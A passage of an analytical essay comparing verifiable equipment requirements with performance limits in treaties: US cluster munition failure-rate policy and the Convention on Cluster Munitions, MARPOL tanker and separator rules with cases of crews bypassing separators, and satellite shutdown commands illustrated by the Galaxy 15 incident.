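In June 2004 a panel of Pentagon advisers began reviewing the failure rates of American munitions. In the Defense Science Board's *Munitions System Reliability* (2005), the panel wrote that the department had no method for recording how often munitions failed in combat, and that the only statistically useful data came from proving grounds. It also suspected that Cohen's goal was making this problem worse by discouraging tests in mud or among trees. Officials measured reliability in acceptance tests, so if more bomblets failed in those conditions, a weapon's managers might appear to have missed the goal.

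The panel also calculated that even at a 1% failure rate, one launcher firing its 12 rockets would leave about 77 duds in less than a minute. At a 5% failure rate, which the panel thought more likely, six launchers firing twice would leave more than 4,600 duds over three square kilometres. Clearing them would take a 300-person unit about five years.

Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a stricter policy on 19 June 2008, three weeks after negotiators in Dublin agreed the Convention on Cluster Munitions. From 2019, it would bar American forces from using cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded, and no commander could waive the limit. Until then, a regional commander had to approve any use of less reliable types. DVIDS's *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* quotes a Pentagon spokeswoman as saying the policy was meant to remove the chance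 that bomblets would stay live after a war, though a 1% limit would still allow some to do so.

Unlike Cohen's goal, the 2008 policy covered existing stock. Only one American weapon met the limit, an air-dropped bomb called the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, whose warheads detect vehicles as they fall. The services had about 3,100 of these in 2004, or 0.06% of their cluster munitions. Unless industry produced replacements within ten years, the policy would amount to a ban.

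### Why the replacements were not ready

The Army replaced its rocket, but only by giving up bomblets. It had been buying a guided rocket that carried them, and stopped in December 2008 because up to 5% of the bomblets were duds, according to the Congressional Research Service. The new warhead scatters 160,000 tungsten fragments instead. It went into production in 2015, well before the deadline.

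Artillery was a bigger problem because the Army's two main types of cluster shell held more than half of all American bomblets. The Army began developing new shells only in 2018, the last year before the limit was due to apply, and did not expect to decide on full production of its anti-armour shell until 2028. To fill the gap, it bought 3,676 Swedish BONUS shells, each with two sensor-fuzed warheads, for $209 million, or about $57,000 a shell.

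Fitting new fuzes to the old bomblets would have been another way to meet the limit. The Defense Science Board estimated that doing this for the whole stock could cost billions of dollars, and warned that the work might create new faults in weapons not designed to be upgraded.

Three companies made over 80% of fuze sales, and their orders jumped during wars and collapsed afterwards, so they had little reason to invest in better designs. Officials sometimes split fuze contracts into components so that small firms could bid. Some of those firms made parts without knowing how they fitted together, which the panel blamed for unreliable fuzes.

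In 2016, Textron announced that it would stop making the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, the only weapon that met the limit, citing fewer orders and the difficulty of getting approval for sales abroad.

On 30 November 2017, thirteen months before the deadline, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan cancelled the limit on use. Regional commanders could now approve the use of older cluster munitions to meet urgent needs, and the services would keep them until they had enough replacements, with no date set. In his memo, Shanahan blamed years of underspending on new systems. A Pentagon spokesman told Inside Defense (*DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions*) that giving up the current stock would have left a "critical capability gap" and risked more military and civilian deaths in a war. Shanahan and the admiral commanding US forces in the Pacific both mentioned North Korea.

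This is a serious argument if the alternative is to fire many more ordinary shells at the same targets. But the department had known for nine years that the gap was coming. It could also have changed the rule at any time, because the 1% limit was a defense secretary's policy, not a treaty obligation.

Shanahan kept a standard for new purchases, but a cluster munition has to meet only one of three conditions:

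- no more than 1% of its bomblets fail, counting only those that the shell or bomb has properly released;
- each bomblet has an internal power source, an electronic self-destruct mechanism, a part that runs out within 15 minutes of arming, and protection against going off through handling if it never armed;
- the Convention on Cluster Munitions does not ban it.

A weapon can therefore qualify without anyone measuring its failure rate.

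### What the Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts

Norway started separate negotiations in 2007 because it and other governments were frustrated with the CCW. The United States, Russia, China, Israel, India and Pakistan stayed out. The participating governments had to decide whether to ban only unreliable cluster munitions or nearly all of them. Exempting bomblets with a self-destruct mechanism would have let many armies keep weapons such as the M85.

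Mark Hiznay of Human Rights Watch argued against failure-rate limits in Common Dreams' *Cluster Bomb Treaty's Moral Force May Deter US* (2008). He accepted that a 1% failure rate might be possible in perfect laboratory conditions, but said the rate in the field was "invariably" higher than manufacturers or government scientists had claimed, so a ban was stronger than a technical fix. "Invariably" may be too strong, but the M85 results support his general point.

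Defenders of the newest cluster munitions thought a broad ban would penalize improvements to the weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *U.N. Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2011) objected that the convention would ban models that had already proved more accurate and reliable than older ones.

The negotiators settled on an exemption based on design. A weapon with explosive submunitions falls outside the ban only if it has all five of these features:

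1. It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each can detect and engage a single target.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The M85 shell meets none of the criteria for exemption from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It carries 49 bomblets, which are far too light and have no sensors or electronics. The Swedish BONUS shell meets all the criteria. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon does not qualify because it releases ten submunitions, one more than allowed, although the Pentagon rated its failure rate below 1%.

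Because this rule specifies equipment, an inspector could check it by opening a shell, counting and weighing the submunitions, and looking for the electronics. The inspector could not tell how often the electronics work, but that matters less than it would for a shell with 72 bomblets, because an exempt weapon can leave at most nine duds.

The Sensor Fuzed Weapon also shows how hard it is to check a failure rate. A Saudi-led coalition used it in Yemen in 2015 and 2016. Human Rights Watch documented six attacks and found that in at least three, some warheads had not left their canisters or had not exploded, which it took as evidence of a failure rate above 1%. But each bomb carries 40 warheads, so even at a true rate of 1%, about a third of bombs would leave at least one dud (1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33). Duds at half the sites are therefore weak evidence that the average failure rate is above 1%.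 Shanahan's definition would also exclude warheads stuck in their canisters, although someone still has to clear them.

The convention's members have largely done what it requires. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the campaigners' annual survey, reports that 42 members have destroyed all their declared stocks, which held 1.49 million cluster munitions and 179 million submunitions. No member has any declared stock left to destroy, and there has been no confirmed use by a member since 2008. Only about half of the members file their annual reports regularly, so part of this record rests on limited reporting. The 179 million submunitions destroyed are only about a quarter of the number the United States alone held in 2004.

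### The rival protocol

The United States changed its position in 2007 and asked the CCW to negotiate on cluster munitions too. *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, by the British campaign group Article 36, describes this as a reaction to Norway's talks. Progress was slow until 2010, when Jesus Domingo, the Philippine diplomat who chaired the negotiations, proposed banning some of the weapons made before 1980.

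The United Nations' *Draft Protocol on cluster munitions* (2011) of June 2011 set out different rules for different weapons:

| Cluster munition | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Made before 1980 | Banned when the protocol took effect, with destruction to follow |
| Made from 1980, without a listed safeguard | Banned, but states could defer for 8 years and then 4 more |
| Made from 1980, with at least one safeguard | Allowed |
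| No more than 1% duds "across the range of intended operational environments" | Outside the protocol |
| Has all five features in the Convention on Cluster Munitions | Outside the protocol |

Each submunition needed only one of these safeguards: a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism, a self-deactivating feature, or a second means of detonation that worked as a self-destruct mechanism. The technical annex required the safeguard to "effectively ensure" that unexploded submunitions would stop working, but it set no failure rate. A government could therefore argue that the M85 qualified because it had a self-destruct mechanism.

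Negotiators tightened the text during the final conference in Geneva. The United Nations' *Draft Protocol on Cluster Munitions* of 23 November 2011 would have allowed a state that had deferred the ban to use the affected weapons only to defend its territory or meet existing security commitments, and only with approval from a senior commander or political authority. A state relying on the 1% exemption would have had to report how it calculated the figure. Weapons more than 40 years old would have had to leave service unless tests confirmed that they were reliable. But nobody would have had the right to inspect a stockpile or repeat a test.

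The draft's supporters included countries with very large stocks of cluster munitions. Their best argument was that the Convention on Cluster Munitions did not bind the governments most likely to use the weapons, while a weaker protocol might bind them. American officials said that cluster munitions made up to half of the artillery and rocket support for some units, and that armies would fire heavier barrages without them. China, Russia and South Korea had said they could not afford to replace all their bomblets with "smart" ones. When the talks failed, India's ambassador expressed disappointment (Mehta, 2011, *Statement by Ambassador Sujata Mehta*).

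Some members of the convention saw value in the idea. According to a reply in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2012), Ireland was willing to negotiate strong, binding rules for states that could not yet join the convention, as long as the rules were compatible with it.

The Cluster Munition Coalition's *A CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions* (2011) called an earlier version of the draft protocol a "complicated mixture of loopholes and unverifiable standards" and argued that adopting it would make cluster munitions seem legitimate again. The Arms Control Association reported that Costa Rica's delegation complained that the text reflected the views of only a limited number of states.

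On the last afternoon, 25 November, the American delegate acknowledged that many countries feared the protocol would appear to authorise the use of cluster munitions. He offered to reword the preamble, according to the United Nations record of the session. More than 50 states still said there was no consensus, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011), and the CCW cannot adopt a protocol without consensus. The conference also ended without a mandate for further work on the subject.

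The transition periods were long, as the opponents said. If the protocol had taken as long to enter into force as the amended mines protocol did, it would have taken effect in mid-2014, and states could have deferred the main ban until mid-2026.

But the draft also restricted transfers, and members could not defer these restrictions. A member could not have given another country any cluster munition made before 1980, and could have transferred newer ones only if they had a safeguard or met an exemption. If the United States had ratified such a protocol, the restrictions would have applied to the shells it sent to Ukraine in 2023.

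### American shells for Ukraine

Since 2009 the US Congress has prohibited the export of cluster munitions unless, "after arming", they leave no more than 1% unexploded ordnance across the range of conditions they are intended for. This limit, like a hazardous dud rate, does not count bomblets that never armed. Even with that exclusion, the Pentagon's arms sales agency found in 2011 that only the Sensor Fuzed Weapon qualified.

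On 7 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine artillery shells with a failure rate above 1%. According to press reports that Landmine Monitor cites, the 1% rule had no waiver clause. The White House instead relied on the Foreign Assistance Act, which lets the president provide weapons despite export restrictions after telling Congress that doing so is vital to American security. A week later the House of Representatives rejected a ban on sending cluster munitions to Ukraine by 276 votes to 147.

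The administration did not say which shells it would send or how many. Briefings to Congress suggested they would be the M864, with 72 bomblets, and the older M483A1, with 88. The Pentagon said that fewer than 2.35% of the bomblets were duds, but that the test data were classified. In older data for the same bomblets, the dud rate was 6% to 14%, and often higher in wind, soft soil or dense vegetation. Mine clearance specialists have frequently reported rates of 10% to 30% for cluster munitions in general.

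These differences become very large over a long war. The figures below assume 100,000 M864 shells, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Source of the failure rate | Failure rate | Duds per shell | Duds from 100,000 shells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2023 | Under 2.35% | Under 1.7 | Under 170,000 |
| Older data on these bomblets | 6–14% | 4.3–10 | 430,000–1 million |
| Mine clearance specialists, cluster munitions in general | 10–30% | 7–22 | 720,000–2.2 million |

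The Pentagon's figure may be accurate for the lots it tested, but outsiders cannot judge it without knowing the sample size, the type of ground and the age of the shells. It is close to the bottom of the 2% to 5% range that some manufacturers claim. The M85's failure rate was about ten times as high in Lebanon as on the test range. Nobody seems to have published a count of American duds in Ukraine that could be used to check the Pentagon's figure, and the presence of Russian cluster munitions on the same battlefields would make such a count difficult.

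### Lithuania, new shells and recent use

Lithuania became the first member to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions when its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The convention still had 112 members in September 2026. In December 2025 the United States and Russia cast the only votes against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the convention. The United States had abstained every year since 2015.

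The United States is also buying cluster munitions again. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make them for the Pentagon, although Israel's last known manufacturer was supposed to have stopped by 2020, according to Mines Action Canada. The weapon is very probably the XM1208, the American version of Israel's M999 shell. The U.S. Army chose the XM1208 to replace its old anti-personnel cluster shells.

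The XM1208 carries nine bomblets, which is within the convention's limit on numbers, but it does not meet the conditions on weight and targeting. Each submunition must weigh more than four kilograms, and nine of them would leave little of a 155 mm shell's roughly 45 kg for the shell itself. The bomblets are also designed to hit people across an area, not to find a single target.

The Army calls the replacements "policy-compliant". Under the 2017 rules, this could mean either that they have a failure rate of 1% or less or that they have the required electronic features. If the Army means the failure rate, it can test the claim fairly cheaply, with 34 shells for each type of ground. If none of the roughly 300 bomblets they carry were duds, that would support the claim with 95% confidence. Publishing the results for mud, snow and woodland would address much of the criticism that the M85 attracted.

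In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 older American-made cluster shells from Türkiye, through Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies. Bulgaria belongs to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which forbids members to transfer these weapons or help anyone else do so.

Iran repeatedly fired cluster munitions at Israel in 2026, and Thailand used them in Cambodia in 2025. Russia, Ukraine and Myanmar used them in both years. None of these countries belongs to the convention. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) also reports that cluster munitions were used in northern Mali in May 2026. Mali is a member, but researchers could not establish who used them. They could not verify reports that Israel used them in Lebanon, or that Israel or the United States used them in Iran.

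Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. Attacks caused 946 of the casualties, and duds and other remnants caused 117. Even if every bomblet had exploded as designed, the attacks would still have caused those 946 casualties. After a war, remnants cause a larger share of casualties because the attacks stop and the duds remain. In Laos, bomblets that American aircraft dropped more than fifty years ago still kill and injure people.

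## Oil tankers: equipment that was installed and monitors that were bypassed

Any port can send an inspector aboard a foreign oil tanker, whereas no country has a right to test another country's cluster shells. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, relies on port inspections. Governments agreed it in 1973 and added to it in 1978, and it entered into force in 1983. Shipowners fitted the tanker equipment it requires, although most shipping states had opposed requiring it.

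### Why tankers dumped oil

An empty tanker floats too high to sail safely, so after unloading it takes on seawater as ballast. The weight pushes the hull down until the propeller is fully under water. Under MARPOL's formula, a 300-metre tanker in ballast must sit at least 8 metres deep amidships (2 + 0.02 × 300).

Tankers used to carry ballast water in their empty cargo tanks. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995), a case study by a University of Oregon political scientist, describes how crews filled some tanks with ballast after a delivery and washed out the others with seawater. Oil clinging to the tank walls mixed with the water, and the captain pumped the mixture into the sea before the ship reached its next loading port.

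About 0.4% of the cargo clung to the tanks, which came to 400 tons per voyage on an average tanker. Tankers dumped a million tons or more each year, about twice as much as accidents spilled. The oil drifted onto beaches and killed seabirds, though scientists disagreed about how much it harmed fish and other marine life.

Captains dumped the oil because that was the cheapest way to get rid of it. The countries that wanted to stop them had little power over foreign ships, and those with large fleets were not very interested in regulating them.

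### Limits on what a ship could discharge

Governments first tried to control the dumping with performance rules. MARPOL has three for tankers, which Mitchell sets out as follows:

- Within 50 miles of the coast, and in specially protected seas, a tanker may discharge only ballast that leaves no visible trace of oil.
- Elsewhere, it may discharge at most 60 litres of oil per mile, a figure that governments later halved.
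- Over a whole ballast voyage, it may discharge at most 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity.

The limit on the total is by far the strictest. A tanker that carries about 100,000 tons of cargo has 400 tons of oil left in its tanks after unloading, and it may discharge less than 7 tons of that. If the only limit had been 60 litres a mile, the ship could have discharged all 400 tons in under 8,000 miles, a distance that many tankers covered on their way back to the Persian Gulf.

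Crews could meet the total limit without new equipment. They pumped the oily washings into one tank, waited for the oil to rise, drained the water from underneath and loaded the next cargo on top of what remained. Done carefully, this saved about $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Oil companies supported the limits, partly because the limits made independent shipowners conserve the companies' oil.

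The limits were hard to enforce. Aircraft crews could spot a slick near the coast but could not measure the litres discharged per mile, and only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute a breach of the per-mile limit. Inspectors at a loading port could check the limit on total discharge, since a tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its washings. But these ports were in oil-exporting countries, which had little to gain from delaying their customers.

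### Separate ballast tanks and washing with crude oil

MARPOL also requires equipment that keeps most of the oil from getting into the water. Segregated ballast tanks hold only ballast and have no connection to the cargo or fuel systems, so the water in them stays clean and the crew can pump it out anywhere. IMO's *Revised Annex I of MARPOL 73/78* (2004), the oil rules that the UN's shipping agency adopted, allows a tanker with these tanks to put ballast in its cargo tanks only in very severe weather or in a few exceptional cases.

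Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with the cargo itself. While the ship is unloading, machines in the tanks spray the walls with crude oil, which dissolves the deposits much better than water does. Pumps then send the oil ashore with the rest of the cargo. Because the spray can build up static electricity in a tank full of flammable vapour, the crew first fills the tank with inert gas, usually cleaned exhaust from the ship's boiler, to keep the oxygen level low.

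The requirements depend on a tanker's age and on its deadweight, the weight it can carry:

| Tanker | Required equipment |
|---|---|
| Crude oil tanker of 40,000 tonnes or more, delivered by 1 June 1982 | Separate ballast tanks or crude oil washing |
| Any oil tanker of 70,000 tonnes or more, delivered after 1979 | Separate ballast tanks |
| Crude oil tanker of 20,000 tonnes or more, delivered after 1 June 1982 | Both |
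| Tanker of 30,000 tonnes or more for refined products, delivered after 1 June 1982 | Separate ballast tanks |

The treaty counts a tanker ordered after 1 June 1979 as delivered after 1 June 1982, even if the yard finished it earlier, so that owners could not escape the newer rules by rushing construction.

Mitchell puts the cost of separate ballast tanks at $5 million per ship, plus $1,500 per voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner. Most shipping states considered the tanks a waste of money, since the discharge limits could in theory protect the sea just as well for less. They accepted the tanks mainly to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost more.

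Governments required double hulls anyway in 1992, for tankers of 5,000 tonnes or more ordered after 6 July 1993. According to IMO's *Tanker safety*, they gave older tankers years to comply because shipyards could not have converted them all at once. After two large spills they moved the deadlines forward, and the last big tankers without protectively placed ballast tanks had to leave service in 2005. The landmine rules, by contrast, never forced states to give up old stock. Governments could also tighten MARPOL more easily than CCW members could agree a new protocol. Amendments like the 2004 revision take effect unless a third of the members object, or members with half the world's merchant tonnage do.

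### Mitchell's comparison

*Regime Design Matters* (Mitchell, 1994) compared compliance with the discharge limits and the equipment rules. The comparison works almost like an experiment because both sets of rules belonged to the same treaty and applied to the same countries over the same period, and shipowners had strong economic reasons to break both. Any difference in compliance should therefore come from how the rules worked, not from the kind of country or industry they applied to.

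Mitchell found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits. Dumping at sea is hard to observe, so measures of compliance with the limits are less certain than counts of ships with the right tanks. The gap was probably larger than measured, because undetected dumping would make compliance with the limits look better.

He gives four reasons for the difference. The equipment rules made violations easier to see, carried penalties that owners took seriously, cost governments little because they used existing inspection systems, and prevented violations instead of punishing them afterwards. In another article that year, Mitchell (1994) wrote that the rules "coerced compliance by preventing most violations".

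To dump oil at sea, a captain needed only a willing crew. To operate a tanker without the required tanks, an owner needed the cooperation of several other businesses and officials:

1. A shipyard had to build a tanker that would be hard to insure, charter or sell.
2. A surveyor had to approve it before it entered service. Governments may delegate this work, and they usually delegate it to classification societies, private organisations that set construction standards for ships and inspect them.
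3. An insurer had to cover it, and insurers normally want a classification society's approval.
4. Port inspectors had to let it leave.

The treaty enforces this with certificates. A government or its surveyor inspects the ship and issues a certificate that lasts at most five years, subject to yearly inspections. The owner may not alter the equipment without permission. If a surveyor finds a serious defect and the owner does not fix it, the surveyor must withdraw the certificate, and the port must detain the ship until it can sail without unreasonable threat to the sea. Detention hurts an owner immediately because an idle tanker earns nothing, whereas a fine for dumping depended on a court case that might never happen.

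Port inspectors check how the equipment is used as well as whether it is installed. Paris MoU's *Crude Oil Washing* (2026), guidance from a group of mainly European port authorities, tells them to check the permanent record of oxygen levels in the inert gas and to make sure the washing machines are running, by sound if necessary. They also confirm that the crew has measured by hand how much oil is left at the bottom of each washed tank. Some of these checks have to be done while the ship is unloading, so crude oil washing is harder to verify than a separate ballast tank, which an inspector can find on any visit.

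Surveys are less dependable for detecting gradual wear. A surveyor can easily confirm that a ballast tank exists but may miss rust in its walls. The tanker Erika sank off France in December 1999, and French and Maltese investigators concluded that corrosion, poor maintenance and inadequate surveys had all contributed.

### Objections to Mitchell's explanation

Owners might have fitted some of the equipment even without the treaty. Crude oil washing pays for part of its cost, because the owner delivers oil that would otherwise have gone into the sea. Most owners of older tankers could choose between washing and separate ballast tanks, so their compliance is weaker evidence that the treaty changed anything. Separate ballast tanks are a better test, because they cost $5 million and earned nothing. After 1982 every large new tanker had to have them. Shipyards no doubt came to include them as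 standard, but this was an effect of the rules, since owners had no economic reason to order them.

Pressure from the United States is a more serious objection. Mitchell's *Intentional Oil Pollution* (1993) describes how Britain led the early efforts against dumping, with moderate power to influence other countries, before the United States took over with a much stronger commitment to the environment and far more power. The United States also passed its own law in 1978, which required separate ballast tanks and crude oil washing. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 1-81* explained how officers would enforce those requirements in 1981, two years before MARPOL entered into force. An owner who wanted to deliver oil to the United States therefore had to meet American requirements whatever the treaty said.

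Comparing the equipment rules with the discharge limits doesn't fully separate the effect of the treaty's design from that of American pressure, because the United States may have pushed harder for the equipment. Some of the equipment rules' success may therefore be due to American power. Still, the United States could use its ports as leverage only because the equipment was visible there. It had no comparable way to check how much oil a tanker had dumped in the middle of the Atlantic.

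The equipment rules also cost more than obeying the discharge limits would have. Mitchell estimated that full compliance with the limits would have removed almost all oil pollution from tankers. In effect, shipowners paid millions of dollars per ship for a rule that inspectors could enforce.

### Separators and the "magic pipe"

MARPOL has another equipment rule that inspectors can check just as easily, but crews have often evaded it. Water, fuel and lubricating oil leak from a ship's engines and collect in the bilge, the lowest part of the hull. With a few exceptions, ships of 400 gross tonnage or more must have a filter or separator that cleans this water until it contains at most 15 parts of oil per million. On ships of 10,000 gross tonnage or more, an alarm must sound and the discharge must stop automatically if the oil content exceeds this limit.

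The crew must also keep an oil record book. An officer signs each entry, the ship's master signs each page, and the ship must keep the book for three years. Port inspectors can read and copy it, and courts must accept certified copies as evidence.

The same surveyors check the separators and the ballast tanks for the same certificate, and the equipment is usually there. A separate ballast tank leaves the crew with no oily ballast to dump, but a separator works only if the crew runs it every time. Running it takes time and uses up filters, and having a port take the waste costs money. An engineer can save time and money by using a portable pump and hose, which seafarers call a "magic pipe", to send bilge water past the separator and into the sea. The treaty forbids fixed pipes that lead directly overboard from oil sludge tanks, but a crew can take a hose apart and hide it before the ship reaches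 port.

American prosecutors have brought many such cases, including these:

- **Evridiki.** The Coast Guard inspected this oil tanker in Delaware Bay in March 2019, after it had delivered a cargo of crude. A jury found that two companies and the chief engineer had tried to deceive the inspectors about the separator and the meter that measures oil content. The companies received fines totalling $3 million and five years' probation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.
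- **Donald.** The chief engineer made false entries in the oil record book and received more than a year in prison. The court ordered the operating company to pay $1.25 million, as the U.S. Department of Justice reported.
- **Swift Winchester.** U.S. Department of Justice's *Shipping Company Fined $2M for Maritime Pollution Offense* reports that V.Ships Norway admitted that this tanker had discharged oily waste and that the record book left it out.
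- **Gannet Bulker.** After a repair went wrong and flooded the engine room, engineers dumped about 10,000 gallons (38,000 litres) of oily water near the mouth of the Mississippi. The chief engineer went to prison for a year and a day. The managing company pleaded guilty in a deal that proposed a $1.75 million fine, four years' probation and outside audits, according to Insurance Journal's *Ship Manager Pleads Guilty to Dumping Oily Water* (2025).
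- **MSC Samira III.** The manager and the owner of this container ship pleaded guilty to concealing illegal discharges and must pay $1.75 million between them, as Schuler (2026), in *MSC Shipmanagement Fined $1.75 Million Over Illegal Oily Waste Discharges*, reported in September.

The methods vary. On the Kriti Ruby, the crew pumped oily waste through the ship's sewage system and hid most of the pumps and hoses before an inspection, according to WorkBoat's *Greek shipping companies, two engineers sentenced in magic pipe case*. The Coast Guard opened a criminal investigation in November 2026 into whether the cruise ship MSC Poesia had sent oily waste into its grey water system, which normally carries sink and shower water, but this is still an allegation (CBS News' *Coast Guard launches criminal investigation into MSC Poesia cruise ship*). The Coast Guard believed that the crew of another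 ship had never used the separator properly during the time aboard of its chief engineer, who went to jail for three months. The Maritime Executive's *Chief Engineer Sentenced to Three Months in Jail* calls the use of magic pipes "all-too-common".

Nobody knows how common bypassing is, since only the discovered cases are known. Inspectors often depend on crew members for evidence. On the Gannet Bulker, a crew member reported the dumping to the Coast Guard through social media. On the Swift Winchester, a crew member gave inspectors photographs and video, according to Professional Mariner's *Tanker manager fined $2 million for gulf oil dumping*. American law encourages informants by letting a court award them up to half the fine. Without an informant, an inspector may see only a working separator and a neat record book that the offenders filled in.

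The record book is still useful in court because prosecutors can charge a company with bringing a false one into an American port, even if the dumping happened far out at sea. The Swift Winchester entered Baton Rouge and Port Arthur in 2022 with a record book the crew knew was false.

The fines are large, but their effect depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose, for illustration, that bypassing the separator saves an owner $50,000 a year. A $2 million fine makes this unprofitable only if the chance of conviction is above 1 in 40 each year ($50,000 ÷ $2,000,000). By contrast, an owner who sent a tanker to sea without ballast tanks would risk being caught at almost every port.

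Each bypass also does much less damage than the old way of handling ballast. The Gannet Bulker dumped about 38 tonnes of liquid, most of it probably water, while an average tanker used to discharge 400 tons of oil into the sea on every voyage. But many more ships have bilge water than carry crude oil, so the total damage could still be large.

### Tankers that operate outside the system

Sanctions on oil exports are now testing how much the equipment rules depend on insurers and classification societies. S&P Global counted 940 tankers that had violated sanctions or were at high risk of doing so, up from 591 in April 2025. Tankers that governments blacklist lose access to insurance and maintenance in many parts of the world. These ships are 20 years old on average, so most were built long after separate ballast tanks became compulsory, and the tanks are part of the hull. The separators are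 more vulnerable because they need new filters, spare parts and regular calibration of their meters.

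## Off commands for satellites and recorders on ships and aircraft

A ship's crew uses an oily-water separator every day and may be tempted to bypass it. Treaties also require devices that matter only after something has gone wrong, such as a switch that turns off a stray satellite's transmitter or a recorder that preserves data from the last hours before a shipwreck. Operators have less reason to tamper with these devices, but a weakness in them may go unnoticed until an emergency.

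### How an off command works

A communications satellite receives signals from the ground, amplifies them and sends them back on another frequency. Many of these satellites are in the geostationary belt, a ring 35,786 km above the equator where a satellite matches the earth's rotation and appears stationary from the ground. Two satellites on the same frequency interfere with each other if they come too close. Over North America, neighbouring satellites are spaced two degrees apart, about 1,470 km, according to The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15* (2010).

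The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio, administers the Radio Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every government. Rule No. 22.1, in ITU's *Space services*, requires every satellite to carry devices that ensure "immediate cessation" of its transmissions by remote command whenever the regulations call for it. The command has to go through three steps:

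1. A ground station sends a coded radio signal.
2. A receiver on the satellite picks it up, and a command unit decodes it.
3. The command unit operates a switch that turns off the transmitter.

If a satellite's receiver or command unit fails, the off command can't reach the switch, but the transmitter can keep running on electricity from the solar panels. The International Amateur Radio Union (IARU 2019) therefore recommends an off command that works independently of all other systems. It also points out that operators who want others to turn off interfering transmitters quickly have to do the same in return.

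Some designers seem to have left the command out anyway. ITU's *Cessation of emissions* (2003), a letter from the agency's radio office to all member governments, warned that satellites in some crowded bands used for research, earth observation and spacecraft control might not systematically include it. The letter gave no numbers, so it shows official concern but not how many satellites lacked the command. For any satellites that did, the rule had stopped at stage three, fitting the feature.

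In American law, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cessation of emissions* accepts a timer or a battery's limited life as well as a ground command, provided that transmissions definitely stop. A two-year battery will eventually stop a satellite's transmissions, but it cannot stop them immediately, as the treaty requires.

### Galaxy 15

On 5 April 2010 Intelsat's television satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to commands. Its transmitter still worked and its solar panels still faced the sun, so it went on rebroadcasting any signal that reached it in its frequency band. *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident* (Weeden, 2011) compares it to an open microphone. Intelsat could no longer fire the thrusters that held the satellite in place, and it drifted east from its position at 133° west towards other satellites.

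The Space Review reports that Intelsat sent its Galaxy 15 satellite between 150,000 and 200,000 commands to switch off or move. When these failed, the company tried a stronger signal meant to overload the satellite's power system and force a shutdown, but that also failed.

After that, Intelsat could only wait for the satellite to lose power. Spinning wheels kept it pointing at the earth. Once the wheels reached their limit, the satellite would turn away, its panels would lose the sun and its battery would drain. Intelsat expected this to happen in the summer, but the battery lasted until 23 December, 262 days after the failure.

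Other companies had to avoid Galaxy 15. The first satellite in its path, AMC 11, supplied programmes to American cable television systems. Its owner, SES, brought in a second satellite and planned to switch traffic between the two as Galaxy 15 passed. Operators carried out 15 such manoeuvres between May and December. In two of them, Galaxy 15 came within 0.4 degrees of a neighbour, or about 290 km, according to Space News's *Software Glitch Blamed for Turning Satellite Into Space Zombie* (2011).

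The operators prevented most of the interference, but on 6 December Galaxy 15 briefly interrupted a feed of satellite data to the US National Weather Service. The satellite also carried equipment that helped aircraft navigate, and midway through the drift it moved too far to serve Alaska. Intelsat estimated its own extra costs for labour and use of ground stations at perhaps less than $1 million.

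Once the battery had drained, the command unit reset itself as designed, and Galaxy 15 began accepting commands again. Satellite Today's *Intelsat Restores Power to Galaxy 15; Recovery Efforts Underway* (2010) reported the recovery six days later. Intelsat concluded that an electrostatic discharge, a sudden spark of built-up charge, had corrupted the satellite's software, and ruled out solar activity. Denig (2010), in a presentation for the US weather agency NOAA, showed that a large magnetic disturbance had struck 48 minutes before the failure and greatly increased the number of particles that can charge a satellite. The timing makes a connection plausible but doesn't prove it.

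Intelsat and the manufacturer, Orbital Sciences, designed software changes for Galaxy 15 and other satellites of the same type. One change makes the satellite shut off its communications equipment if it receives no specific ground commands for 21 days. On Galaxy 15 this timer would have run out on 26 April, about four weeks before the satellite reached AMC 11. The length is a compromise, because a timer that is too short could cut off customers while engineers repair a ground station.

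A timer works even if the receiver fails, because the lack of a signal triggers it. However, this timer runs as software, and bad software disabled Galaxy 15. The changes also include protection against a similar discharge, but only another failure in orbit would fully test them.

### Whether anyone can check an off command

Galaxy 15 had an off command but could not use it, so the rule passed stage three but failed at stage four, working in use. It is unclear whether this broke No. 22.1, which requires satellites to be fitted with devices, as Galaxy 15 was, but also requires those devices to "ensure" that transmissions stop.

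Outsiders can do little to check in advance whether a satellite's off command works. The ITU does not inspect satellites, and after launch nobody can. A government can examine the design before it grants a licence. Monitoring stations on the ground can detect whether a satellite is transmitting, but they can't confirm that the off command works unless the operator uses it. This monitoring is optional, because ITU's *Monitoring of radio emissions from spacecraft at monitoring stations* (2019) only encourages governments to consider whether they need it.

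### Voyage data recorders on ships

After the container ship Sea Witch collided with the oil tanker Esso Brussels in 1973, the US transport accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), asked the Coast Guard to require automatic recorders on large ships. The Coast Guard did not do so. According to NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), interest in recorders grew after the ferry Estonia, which had none, sank in the Baltic in 1994 and 852 people died. The first requirement to carry them took effect in July 2002 under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety.

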